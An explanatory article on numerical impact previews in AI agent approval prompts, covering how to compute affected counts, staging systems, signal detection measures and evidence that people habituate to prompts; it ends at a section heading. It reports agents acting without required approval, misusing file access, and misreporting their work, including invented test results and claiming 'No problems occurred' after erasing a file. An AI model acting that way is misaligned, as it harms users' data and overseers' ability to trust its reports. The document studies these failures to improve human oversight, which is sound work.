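# Do numerical impact previews help people judge what an AI agent is about to do?

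## What an impact preview is and what it should improve

An AI agent is a program that connects a language model to other software so that it can take actions, such as searching a mailbox, editing a file, running a database command or paying an invoice. Before taking an action with lasting effects, many agents show an approval prompt, which asks a person to approve or refuse the action. An impact preview is the part of that prompt that shows the action's expected effects, especially its scale (how many records, people or pounds it affects) and its reversibility (whether someone can undo it, how completely, until when, and how much money or effort that would take).

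Suppose that a company asks an agent to tidy its customer database. The agent proposes to delete 12,000 of the 40,000 records. Of those 12,000, 120 belong to customers with open orders. The company keeps last night's backup for seven days, and those seven days are the recovery window, the time in which it can still undo the deletion. The employee who has to decide might see the proposal as a bare command:

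```
DELETE FROM customers WHERE last_activity < '2024-12-01';
```

Or the prompt might carry a one-line description, such as "Remove inactive customer records". With an impact preview it might read:

> This action will delete 12,000 of 40,000 customer records (30%).
> 120 of these records have open orders.
> You can restore the deleted records from last night's backup for seven days.

The command shows anyone who reads SQL, the language of most databases, exactly which rule the agent applied, but not how many records meet it. The description gives neither the rule nor the number, so it would read the same for 12 records as for 12,000. It also uses the agent's own word, "inactive", which is doubtful for 120 customers who are waiting for goods.

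### How agents ask at present

An agent's model produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool (here the database connection) and its arguments (here the DELETE command). The surrounding software, not the model, executes the call and can wait for somebody to approve it first. Under the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, a human should always be able to deny a call and applications should show confirmation prompts, but the design of those prompts is up to each application.

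Approval of this kind is common. Wang, Li and Tian found it in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they examined in April 2026 (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, 2026). They note that one coding task can trigger dozens of approval prompts, and that users tire of these and click through them.

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tested five commercial agents by hand in May and June 2026: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. They gave the chatbots access to a test email account and the desktop agents access to a folder, set tasks under each available setting, and then tried to withdraw the permission. Four of the five agents relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that fell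 under a permission, and they found no way to grant approval in advance.

When the agents did not ask for approval, users had little control and often could see little of what was happening. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. Codex let users have an AI reviewer handle approvals, but only for all tools in a session at once. The Claude chatbot had three settings, "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Blocked", but it created an email draft without asking even when set to "Needs approval". Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. These products change quickly, so some details may be out of date.

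Two of their observations limit what any impact preview can achieve. First, a figure can't help if the software skips the prompt on its own. Second, one approval can cover more than one action. When Claude Cowork asks to delete files in a folder, the permission lasts for that session, even if the user leaves and returns later, so nobody can know when they click how much the agent will eventually delete. A preview can include a count only if the prompt is about one particular action.

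### What designers recommend showing

Cloudscape Design System's *User authorized actions* (2025), an Amazon guideline, says an authorisation dialog should describe the proposed change and its potential consequences, and list the affected resources with their unique identifiers. The dialog should also tell users whether the change is permanent before they decide. Serious or irreversible actions should require an additional confirmation. The button should name the action, such as "Delete".

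AWS's guidance for engineers, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent takes alone, those it takes while an operator is kept informed, and those that wait for approval. It says a request for approval should include the action, the agent's reasoning, an impact assessment and the execution history, but leaves open what the impact assessment should contain.

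Neither guideline calls for the number of affected items or their share of the total. A list of identifiers works for one server or for five, but nobody will read 12,000 customer numbers. In one Cloudscape example, a user wants to delete a storage bucket, and the assistant explains that it will first delete the objects inside, "if any", without counting them. The prototype in *The Power of Meta Access in the Software of the Future* (2026), a chat application whose assistant can change the user's settings, would also have trouble with large operations. Its confirmation card shows the target and the old and new values. For bulk operations, where the paper calls a preview essential, the card lists every proposed change. That works for a few dozen chats, but a preview for the customer database needs a summary figure instead.

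### Five steps from the figure to the decision

Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop* provides a checklist of the points at which a security message can fail to produce the behaviour its designers want. The checklist builds on a model from research into product warnings, which Mayhorn and Wogalter's *Preface to the Special Issue* summarises. In that model, a warning affects behaviour only if it gets through every stage: attention, comprehension and memory, beliefs and attitudes, and motivation. Cranor added, among other things, the possibility that the message is wrong or that an attacker has tampered with it. For an impact preview, the checklist reduces to five steps.

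1. The figure is correct. If deleting a customer also deletes that customer's invoices, "12,000 records" is too low.
2. The person notices it. Someone who has approved thirty prompts since breakfast may click before reaching the number. This is habituation, the decline in attention to a message that people have seen many times.
3. The person understands it. The reader has to grasp that the 120 are part of the 12,000, and that the chance to restore them runs out.
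4. The person gives it weight. It is possible to read 12,000 correctly and feel no more concern than at 1,200.
5. It changes the decision. A worried reader may still approve, because the job is late or because the prompt offers no way to delete only the other 11,880.

The chance of failure grows with each step. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, the preview would work about one time in three. In practice the steps are not independent, and Cranor warns against reading the framework as a strict sequence, since people skip some stages and repeat others. An error at the first step can also harm later ones, because users who have seen false alarms from an indicator may take its next message less seriously, even when it is correct.

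Cranor would also have designers first ask whether a person needs to make the decision at all. If the company never wants to delete a customer with an open order, a rule in the software can block those 120 deletions without anyone having to notice a figure. A preview is for decisions that no rule settles, such as whether it is sensible to delete 30% of the database, which it may well be if the database is full of old duplicates.

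### Telling harmful proposals from harmless ones

An interface can easily make people refuse more often, probably just by colouring every request red and requiring a typed confirmation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores approval interfaces on both the unsafe approval rate, which is the share of harmful or unauthorised proposals that people approve, and the legitimate approval rate, which is the share of harmless, authorised proposals that they approve. A good preview lowers the unsafe approval rate without changing the legitimate approval rate. If both fall, the two rates alone don't show whether people have become better judges or just more reluctant to approve.

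Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint signals from noise, separates the two possibilities. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to the human oversight of AI in general. The theory assumes that each proposal looks more or less dangerous to the person reading it. Harmful proposals look more dangerous on average, but the two groups overlap, and the person refuses whatever looks more dangerous than some cutoff. Let H be the share of harmful proposals that people refuse (one minus the unsafe approval rate) and F the share of harmless proposals that they refuse (one minus the legitimate approval rate). In the formulas that Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give for any such yes-or-no task:

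d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average harmful and the average harmless proposal as they appear to the reader. When d' is 0, the reader cannot tell harmful proposals from harmless ones. The criterion, c, is the distance of the reader's cutoff from the midpoint between those two averages. Here, a negative c means the reader leans towards refusal, and a positive c means the reader leans towards approval.

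For example, suppose reviewers see 100 harmful and 100 harmless clean-up proposals, at first with only a one-line description. Preview A then adds the total number of records in large red type. Preview B instead adds the number of records with open orders, which is high for many of the harmful proposals and near zero for the harmless ones.

| Prompt | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | d' | c |
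|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 50 | 10 | 50% | 90% | 1.28 | 0.64 |
| Preview A | 80 | 33 | 20% | 67% | 1.28 | −0.20 |
| Preview B | 80 | 10 | 20% | 90% | 2.12 | 0.22 |

Both previews cut the unsafe approval rate from 50% to 20%. Preview A only makes people warier, since d' does not change and they refuse 23 more harmless proposals. Accuracy still rises from 70% to 73.5%, so anyone who looked at accuracy alone would count preview A as an improvement. Preview B makes people better at telling harmful proposals from harmless ones. It also lowers c, even though people refuse exactly as many harmless proposals as before, because harmful proposals now look more dangerous and this shifts the midpoint between the two kinds. Since c falls in both cases, it is safer to look at d' first.

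The example also suggests showing figures that tend to differ between harmful and harmless proposals, since only those can raise d'. Many legitimate clean-ups also involve large totals, so the employee may learn little from "12,000 records" unless she knows roughly how many to expect. The 120 open orders are much better evidence that something has gone wrong.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to preview A, but with AI reviewers instead of people. Five language models accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's stated requirements. The recommendations came with either no account of the checking process or accounts of varying detail. The models caught 99.3% of the bad recommendations with no account and 100% with the most detailed one, but the most susceptible model went from rejecting 58% of the good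 recommendations to rejecting 96%. Two Anthropic models barely changed. The evidence against each bad recommendation was always on screen, so the catch rate had almost no room to rise, and the experiment could detect harm from added detail far more easily than benefit. People may react differently, but measuring only how many errors the reviewers caught would have missed the false rejections.

The distinction also matters when choosing a remedy. Factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, and Stanislaw and Todorov report that the usual cause is a drift in the criterion. Remedies for that drift would fail if the inspectors had instead become worse at seeing faults. Similarly, an employee who approves too much because she is in a hurry needs different help from one who cannot tell a bad deletion from a good one.

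Both measures assume that apparent danger follows a normal curve with the same spread for harmful and harmless proposals. Testing this assumption requires graded ratings, because plain approve-or-refuse data cannot test it. Small samples are also a problem. Each participant in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues judged six harmful proposals, and anyone who refuses all six has an H of 1, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds a half to the number of refusals and one to the number of proposals, which turns six out of six into 6.5 out of 7, or 0.93.

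Companies sometimes want people to be more wary. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard rule for people who check AI-assisted work: the best cutoff depends on how rare errors are and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Over-reliance then means using a cutoff that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion means using one that is too strict. The rarity of errors matters a lot here. Suppose that only 100 of 10,000 proposals are harmful and that the rates in the table still hold. Compared with the one-line description, preview A stops 30 more harmful proposals and blocks 2,277 more harmless ones, or about 76 for each harm it prevents. That is worthwhile only if a wrongful deletion does the company more than about 76 times as much harm as a needless refusal. Preview B also stops 30 more harmful proposals but blocks no additional harmless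 ones.

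## How the numbers in a preview are computed

Software has to produce a figure such as "12,000 of 40,000 customer records", usually before the records are deleted. It can do this in several ways, and each misses different things.

Many agents show no numbers. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files between February 2024 and March 2026. In 31 of them, one cause was an approval prompt that showed a command but not its effects. Some of these commands were long one-liners that are hard to interpret. Others were short but no clearer. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it means approving any code in the script.

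Of the 290 reports, 207 described confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack. In the reports that made clear whether and when the user noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed immediately, 10% noticed later and 8% never did. The reports of unnoticed harm came from security researchers and typically involved the silent theft of passwords or keys. Of the cases where the report mentioned recovery, 40% were unrecoverable and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. These shares may not hold for agent mistakes in general. People don't report harm they haven't noticed, so the true share of unnoticed harm is probably higher. They also rarely report a mistake they fixed in a minute, so the true share of unrecoverable cases is probably lower.

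### Counts, dry runs and plans

The simplest way to get a figure is to turn the deletion into a question:

```
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE last_activity < '2024-12-01';
```

The answer, 12,000, is exact at the moment the query runs, and a second query can find the 120 customers with open orders. But the first query counts only rows in the customer table. If deleting the customers also deletes their 31,000 invoices, which is called a cascade, the command removes 43,000 records, and a preview that correctly counts the customers still gives the employee the wrong idea of the scale. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, leaves cascaded rows out of the row count it returns even after a real deletion, so the software has to count the invoices separately. A trigger, a small program that the database runs whenever a table changes, may also send each deleted customer a goodbye email.

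A dry run often catches more, because the tool that will do the work also prepares the report. Terraform, a program that creates and removes servers and databases to match a configuration file, compares the file with what already exists and prints a plan. The plan might end with "1 to add, 0 to change, 3 to destroy", which counts resources regardless of what they contain. One of the three to be destroyed could be an idle test server and another the database that holds all 40,000 customer records. The plan also leaves out anything that depends on those resources but isn't in the configuration, such as a colleague's spreadsheet that reads from the database every night.

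Counts and dry runs can both go out of date. Suppose the prompt appears at nine. At ten, a colleague imports 3,000 old customer records from a company the firm has bought. When the employee approves the command at eleven, it applies its rule to the table as it now stands and deletes 15,000 records.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Approved Actions*, describe the same problem with invoices. An application approves marking an invoice as paid, and then somebody puts the vendor on a blocklist. Their system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to one version of the data and to a single execution, so the approval lapses if the data change. Terraform similarly rejects a saved plan if its record of the infrastructure has changed since. For the customer database, a simpler fix is to save the 12,000 customer numbers along with the preview and delete only those. This protects the 3,000 imported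 records, but not a customer on the list who placed an order at half past ten. The software should therefore also recount the open orders just before the deletion and, if the number has changed, ask for approval again.

### Making the change and holding it back

With staging, the software carries out the operation but keeps the result provisional until somebody accepts it. A database does this with a transaction, a group of changes that become permanent together or not at all. The software can delete the 12,000 customers inside a transaction, count the rows removed from each table, and then commit the changes or roll them back.

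EffectMatch uses transactions in this way. In one example, an agent changes an invoice from "pending" to "paid", and a trigger adds a notification that nobody approved. The audit records inside the transaction list both changes, and EffectMatch rolls both back. On 206 public business tasks, EffectMatch preserved every clean execution and stopped every incorrect commit that Zhang and colleagues tried. It checks the changes against a list that the application approved in advance, without showing the changes to a person, but the same records could supply the figures for a preview. One drawback is that an open transaction locks the rows it has changed. If the employee goes to lunch before deciding, her colleagues can't edit any of those 12,000 customer records until she returns.

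YoloFS, the file system that Zhong and colleagues built in response to the incident reports, stages an agent's changes in a separate store. The agent sees its changes as if they had been made, but the real files stay the same. After each command, the agent gets a summary of the files that changed, and it can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user gets a list of the net changes and decides whether to commit them. The agent cannot commit them itself.

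Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Without YoloFS, the coding agent Claude Code allowed the damage in 10 of them. With YoloFS, and with no instruction to look for damage, it noticed and reversed the changes in 8. In the other 3, it accepted the changes as part of the job. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original, and the agent noted the deletion but considered it normal. The changes in all three were still waiting for review, so a user could have rejected them, but the experiment did not test whether users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made unexpected changes easy to spot.

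The result also depends on who reads the list. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks of the same type and ran YoloFS on them without a human reviewer. The agent undid changes in 66 of the tasks, but 33 of the other 36 ended in harm. Overall, 35.3% of the tasks ended in harm. Their own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and reports the effects to a separate language model, which decides whether to keep them. With Caper, the rate of harm fell to 7.8%.

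Staging software reports changes in whatever units it monitors. In one of the Caper tasks, a database update also dropped three tables. Caper monitors files, so its report showed a file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. This was enough for the approving model to block the command. The employee would learn much less from a similar report about the customer database, because a change in file size doesn't show how many customers are gone.

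Staging also can't undo an email, a payment or a leaked password. Wu and colleagues ran a second set of 682 tasks, some of which involved leaks, and 21.2% ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 19.7% with no approval step. The difference is small, but undoing file changes clearly did not help much there. Caper cuts off network access during the trial run and reports the connections the command tried to make. The trial may therefore differ from a run with network access, and a program that depends on the time or chance may also behave differently when it runs again.

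### Following effects into other systems

Some actions affect live systems that nobody can copy or freeze, such as a login service that twenty other programs rely on. For these, software can use a map of which services call which others to count every service that depends, directly or indirectly, on the affected one. The count shows how far the effects might spread but not how bad they would be, and it can miss services if the map lacks some connections.

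A simulation can estimate the severity as well. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, present GuardedAct, a system that checks the repairs an AI model proposes for a failing web application. It builds a simplified replica of the application, replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds. It then computes the "blast radius" of the action a:

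B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)

The sum covers every service s within three links of the action's target. The weight w(s) is the service's traffic, scaled between 0 and 1, and p(s | a) is the estimated probability that the action degrades the service. GuardedAct sets this probability to the share of the simulated minute in which either the service's error rate is more than five percentage points above normal or its 99th-percentile response time (which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed) is more than 50% above normal.

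Suppose that a proposed restart would affect three services:

| Service | Traffic weight | Probability of degradation | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Checkout | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| Invoicing | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Blast radius | | | 0.41 |

Since the weights here add up to 1, the result means that the restart would, on average, degrade services carrying 41% of the traffic. The sum doesn't show how the risk is spread across services. It would also be 0.41 if each service had a probability of 0.41, but here invoicing is almost certain to be degraded. Traffic is a rough guide to importance, since a payroll service may get few requests and still matter a lot on payday.

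GuardedAct then converts the figure into a label of low, medium or high risk, with cutoffs at the 33rd and 66th percentiles of 50 past incidents. If the cutoffs are 0.20 and 0.40, the restart, at 0.41, is "high", as is an action that scores 0.95, but an action that scores 0.39 is "medium". Because the cutoffs come from the company's own history, about a third of its past incidents count as high however mild they were, so "high" at one company may be less serious than "medium" at another. An operator who gets only the label also can't tell that invoicing is the main concern.

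A separate score, the rollback confidence, determines whether GuardedAct asks a person at all:

RC(a) = 1 − [B(a) / Bmax] × [1 − r(a)]

Here r(a) is a fixed rating of how easily someone can undo that type of action, from 0.10 for a restart to 0.90 for a configuration rollback. Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident. By default, a person reviews any action that scores below 0.6. If the model proposes only one repair, B(a) equals Bmax, so the blast radius does not affect the score. A person then reviews every restart but no configuration rollbacks, however many services the action would disrupt.

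Across 500 trials on one test application, GuardedAct's repairs degraded 5.2% of previously healthy services, compared with 25.6% when the model's repairs ran unchecked. GuardedAct passed 35% of actions to a person. The simulation therefore worked well as a filter, at least on an application whose dependencies were fully mapped. Cai and colleagues did not measure whether operators made better decisions when they had the figure.

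### Asking the model

The simplest way to produce a figure is to have the model write an estimate into the prompt, which requires no extra software. The estimate can also cover matters that no query does, such as how a customer might react to an email. But unless the model has run a check, the estimate is a prediction based on text.

Wu and colleagues measured how much difference this makes using 102 dangerous tasks, each paired with a safe version that had the same request and command but harmless code in the tool the command ran. They gave the approving model no information about the command's effects, a language model's prediction of them based on the command and the files it referred to, or the effects Caper had observed.

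| Information for the approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No effects | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The predictions prevented a lot of harm, slightly more than the observations did, but with predictions the approver still blocked most of the safe twins. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. When the approver was given observed effects, it blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked only 1.0% of the safe twins, a sensitivity (d') of about 3.3. TS-Guard, a safety model that reads only the request and the conversation history, blocked 8.8% of each, so its d' was 0. The approver in all these tests was a model, and people may respond differently to the same reports.

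In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), agents had to list all their intended changes before starting. The share of tasks with unintended side effects fell from 18.3% to 13.0% for GPT-5.4, from 25.2% to 20.0% for Kimi K2.5 and from 24.3% to 13.0% for Qwen 3.5 Plus. Only the reduction for Qwen 3.5 Plus was statistically significant. Such a list is of limited use against side effects because it omits any cascade the agent didn't predict.

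Agents can also be wrong about their own actions. In the clean-up example, the agent might write "Removes 12,000 inactive customers, none with open orders" after checking the date of last activity but not the orders table. Zhong and colleagues found that in 68% of the incidents where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it made false claims, such as invented test results or recovery steps. One agent reported "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. EffectMatch takes its record of changes from the database because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent that reports its own effects would only be vouching for itself. An agent can still write the sentences of a preview, as long as other software fills in the numbers.

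### Ranges, round numbers and unknowns

A precise figure can also be an estimate. Counting rows in a very large table is slow, so a developer might use the database's quick estimate, which is based on a sample of the table. For the customer deletion, where the real count is 12,000, the estimate might be 11,874. This looks more exact than the real count because it isn't a round number, so the employee would probably assume that the software had counted the records. But the same estimate could appear if the true number were 9,000 or 15,000.

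People tend to take precision as a sign of confidence. The Association for Psychological Science's *New Research From Psychological Science* summarises an experiment by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer in which participants in a price-guessing game preferred help from audience members who had made more precise suggestions. But *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* reports that people found health risks more believable, and remembered them better, as whole numbers than with decimals. *Psychological AI* describes an experiment in which people who read that a university had admitted 30,000 transfer students later recalled a number closer to the true 28,752 than people who had read the exact figure. An estimate of 11,874 should therefore appear as 12,000, with some sign that it is an estimate.

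*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with short news texts, one of them on the live BBC News website. Some readers saw only a figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people in the UK. Others also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or a sentence saying that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be higher or lower. Adding only the word "estimated" or "around" did not make readers think the number was any less certain.

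Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by only 0.15 standard deviations and had almost no effect on trust in the people who produced it. The vague sentence lowered trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the people who produced it by 0.21. On the BBC website, a range made the unemployment rate seem less certain but did not significantly change trust in the number or the statisticians.

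A preview is a forecast, and people might react differently to uncertainty about the future than to uncertainty about the present. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this in the UK with current and predicted COVID-19 deaths. Giving a range did not significantly lower trust in either figure, but a vague caveat lowered trust in both. In a larger experiment with 10,519 people in 12 countries, a range lowered trust in a hospitalisation figure by only 0.15 points on a seven-point scale, while a caveat lowered it by 0.26. Dries, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources*, pooled 28 studies and found no overall effect of communicating uncertainty on trust in the source.

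So developers have little reason to fear that a range will put users off, but it is less clear whether users will understand it. In the UK experiment by Kerr and colleagues, people who saw a range rated the number as no more uncertain than people who saw none did, so some of them may have ignored it. In one of the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the width of the range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. An employee might therefore react similarly to "11,900 to 12,100" and "6,000 to 18,000". Holst, Woloshin and colleagues (2025) tested understanding directly in *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults' Understanding*, using the results of a medical trial. Depending on the group, between 21% and 36% of the people who saw a margin of error interpreted it correctly, compared with at most 4% of those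 who did not see one. That is a large improvement, but most people still got it wrong. For a deletion, "up to 15,000 records" may be easier to use than a range, since the employee mainly needs to know the worst case.

A good preview makes people question and check doubtful figures, so trust is also not the right goal in itself. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) studied how people use language models' answers. Marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the model more often, with no sign that it helped them find errors. Marking it on the relationships between statements led them to check less themselves. A range beside a model's estimate might have a similar effect by giving the impression that somebody has already checked the estimate.

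Sometimes the software has no basis even for a range, and the preview should then state that the effect is unknown. EffectMatch has a category for this. It labels an execution "exact" if the changes match the approved ones, "diverged" if they don't, and "indeterminate" if it can't establish that it has found all the changes. An indeterminate result stops any automatic next step. Caper's reports likewise state how many events they omit, and Terraform prints "known after apply" beside values that it can't work out in advance. For the customer database, a preview might read:

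> This action will delete 12,000 customer records and between 29,000 and 33,000 invoices (estimated from a sample).
> Any effect on emails to customers is unknown because this preview does not cover the mailing system.

Without the second line, the employee would probably assume that the deletion sends no emails. Seeing that line, she can ask whoever runs the mailing system before she approves.

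## Whether people read the preview

The line about the mailing system helps only if the employee reads it, and habituation may stop her from doing so.

### How habituation develops

People can become habituated to messages without being lazy or deciding to stop checking them. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues explain this with a theory from neuroscience in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018). In this theory, people form a mental model of a message when they first see it. They automatically compare later messages with that model, and if a message seems similar enough, they rely on the model and pay less attention to the message itself.

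In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in the visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared, and kept falling after that. Vance and colleagues scanned 15 people's brains and tracked their eyes on five consecutive days. On average, people's eyes stopped 9.1 times on each warning on the first day and 7.4 times on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

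The prompts also look alike, so the request to delete 12,000 customers comes in the same box, with the same buttons, as dozens of earlier requests to read a file. People can also bring the habit from other software. In *Trained to accept?* (2010), Böhme and Köpsell showed twelve versions of a consent dialog to 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. Polite wording and buttons that stressed free choice made people less likely to consent. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more blindly people accepted it, presumably because they had clicked through so many licence agreements. An employee might therefore ignore an impact preview the first time she sees one.

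Approving without reading also rarely has a bad outcome. If one proposal in 200 is harmful, an employee who approves everything is right 199 times, and each time she learns that she didn't need to read the prompt. She may learn nothing from the harmful one. If the customers with open orders start to complain after ten days, the recovery window will have closed, and she may not connect their complaints with an approval she has forgotten.

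Clicking "Approve" brings an immediate reward because the agent gets back to work. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues note in *Bridging the Gap* that people may always choose whichever option lets them continue, especially if they don't understand the risk. Experts who understand a warning also dismiss it when they find it unimportant. Refusing is less rewarding. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents then look for another route, which may produce another prompt. The software practitioners in that study said they had become less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review when they were in a hurry.

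### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a direct test of how often people catch a dangerous request. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a study of coding with Claude Code in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt did not run anything dangerous.

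Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, a classifier that reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed 6 that testers had refused.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in showing that people do badly. The testers had no files of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful than they would be at work. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Part of the drop from 17% to 5% could come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

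Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the harmless prompts in the experiment, so readers can't calculate d', the measure of how well people tell harmful proposals from harmless ones. If testers refused 3% of harmless prompts throughout, d' fell from about 0.9 early in a session to about 0.2 after 50 prompts, and by the end they could hardly tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. But if their refusals of harmless prompts also fell, from 3% to about 0.5%, d' stayed the same and they had only become more willing to approve.

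Every tester in the study saw an ordinary prompt with a command in it, so the 13.6% measures how people respond to ordinary prompts, not to impact previews. Some of the 910 testers who approved the command may have looked at it without understanding what it would do, and a preview might have helped them. Others may not have looked at all, and they would have missed a preview too. The results don't show how many testers were in each group.

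### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in everyday use. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too, and the high rate alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading. But users reject 39% of Claude's plans. They may reject a plan just because they had something else in mind, so the two rates can't be used to compare how well people detect harm in commands and in plans. They do show that people who approve almost every command still reject many plans.

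Many users avoid the prompts altogether. They can run the agent in a sandbox, which isolates its tools, or switch off every permission prompt, as described in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off. Automatic approval was one of the causes in 80 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. Some of these users had turned it on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

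People also seem to approve AI agents' work more readily as months pass. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Across 11,429 reviews, they approved 30.1% of submissions in the first half of their time as reviewers and 36.8% in the second half. Between their earliest and latest reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The approval rate for human-written code fell over the same period in the same projects, so the reviewers had not become more lenient overall.

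Yu and colleagues consider habituation the most likely explanation, but they did not directly measure whether the agents' code had improved. Better code would also justify more approvals and fewer comments. Even at the end, these reviewers approved a far smaller share of submissions than Claude Code users do of permission prompts. Reviewing code is a task in itself, while a permission prompt usually interrupts some other task.

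### Browser warnings and hospital alarms

Researchers studied the same problem in web browsers for years before agents existed. Early laboratory studies suggested that people ignored most security warnings, but many participants felt safe there or wanted to finish the task. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) therefore used anonymised data on 25.4 million warnings from people's own Chrome and Firefox browsers.

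Click-through rates varied a lot by browser and type of warning. Users clicked through 7.2% of Firefox's warnings about malicious software and 9.1% of its warnings about phishing (fake sites that try to steal passwords). For Chrome, the rates were 23.2% and 18.0%. Users clicked through 70.2% of Chrome's warnings about certificates, the files that prove a website's identity, compared with 33.0% of Firefox's. Of those who clicked through Chrome's certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds.

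Chrome's certificate warning stated which of several errors had occurred, and the most common error was also the one that people dismissed fastest and most often:

| Error | Share of certificate warnings | Clicked through | About half had clicked within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong website name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

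Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue. Another possible reason is that Chrome did not remember a user's earlier decision, so someone who often visited a harmless site with a faulty certificate saw the same warning every time and was right to dismiss it quickly.

The table also suggests that some people read the warning, since their response depended on the type of error. In Firefox, which didn't mention the type in its main warning, it made little difference to what people did in a second, later dialog. Chrome users opened the explanation in only 1.6% of cases, and no Firefox user in the data opened "Technical Details". If a preview hid the 120 open orders behind a "Show details" link, probably few people would see them.

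These rates may be too optimistic for agents. Browsers that showed Chrome's certificate warning showed it fewer than four times on average in about five weeks, and a coding agent asks for approval far more often than that. The browser warnings also filled the whole page and told people to turn back. Even a low click-through rate doesn't prove that people understood the warning. A later redesign of Chrome's certificate warning made many more people turn back but failed to explain the threat.

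Hospital alarms are closer to agent prompts in number. Pan, in *The Approval Prompt Nobody Reads*, cites a count from one children's hospital, where 5,300 alarms sounded in one day and 95% of them were false. That leaves 265 real alarms, an average of one every five and a half minutes. A nurse can therefore infer little from the sound of an alarm alone, though the count doesn't measure how often staff missed a real one.

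Unlike a false alarm, an impact preview can be accurate and still give the employee no reason to refuse. For example, "This action will delete 12,000 records" may refer to 12,000 duplicates that the company wants to delete. More accurate figures would therefore do little to reduce the number of previews she reads unnecessarily, and the software would have to prompt her less often.

### Rare harms are easier to miss

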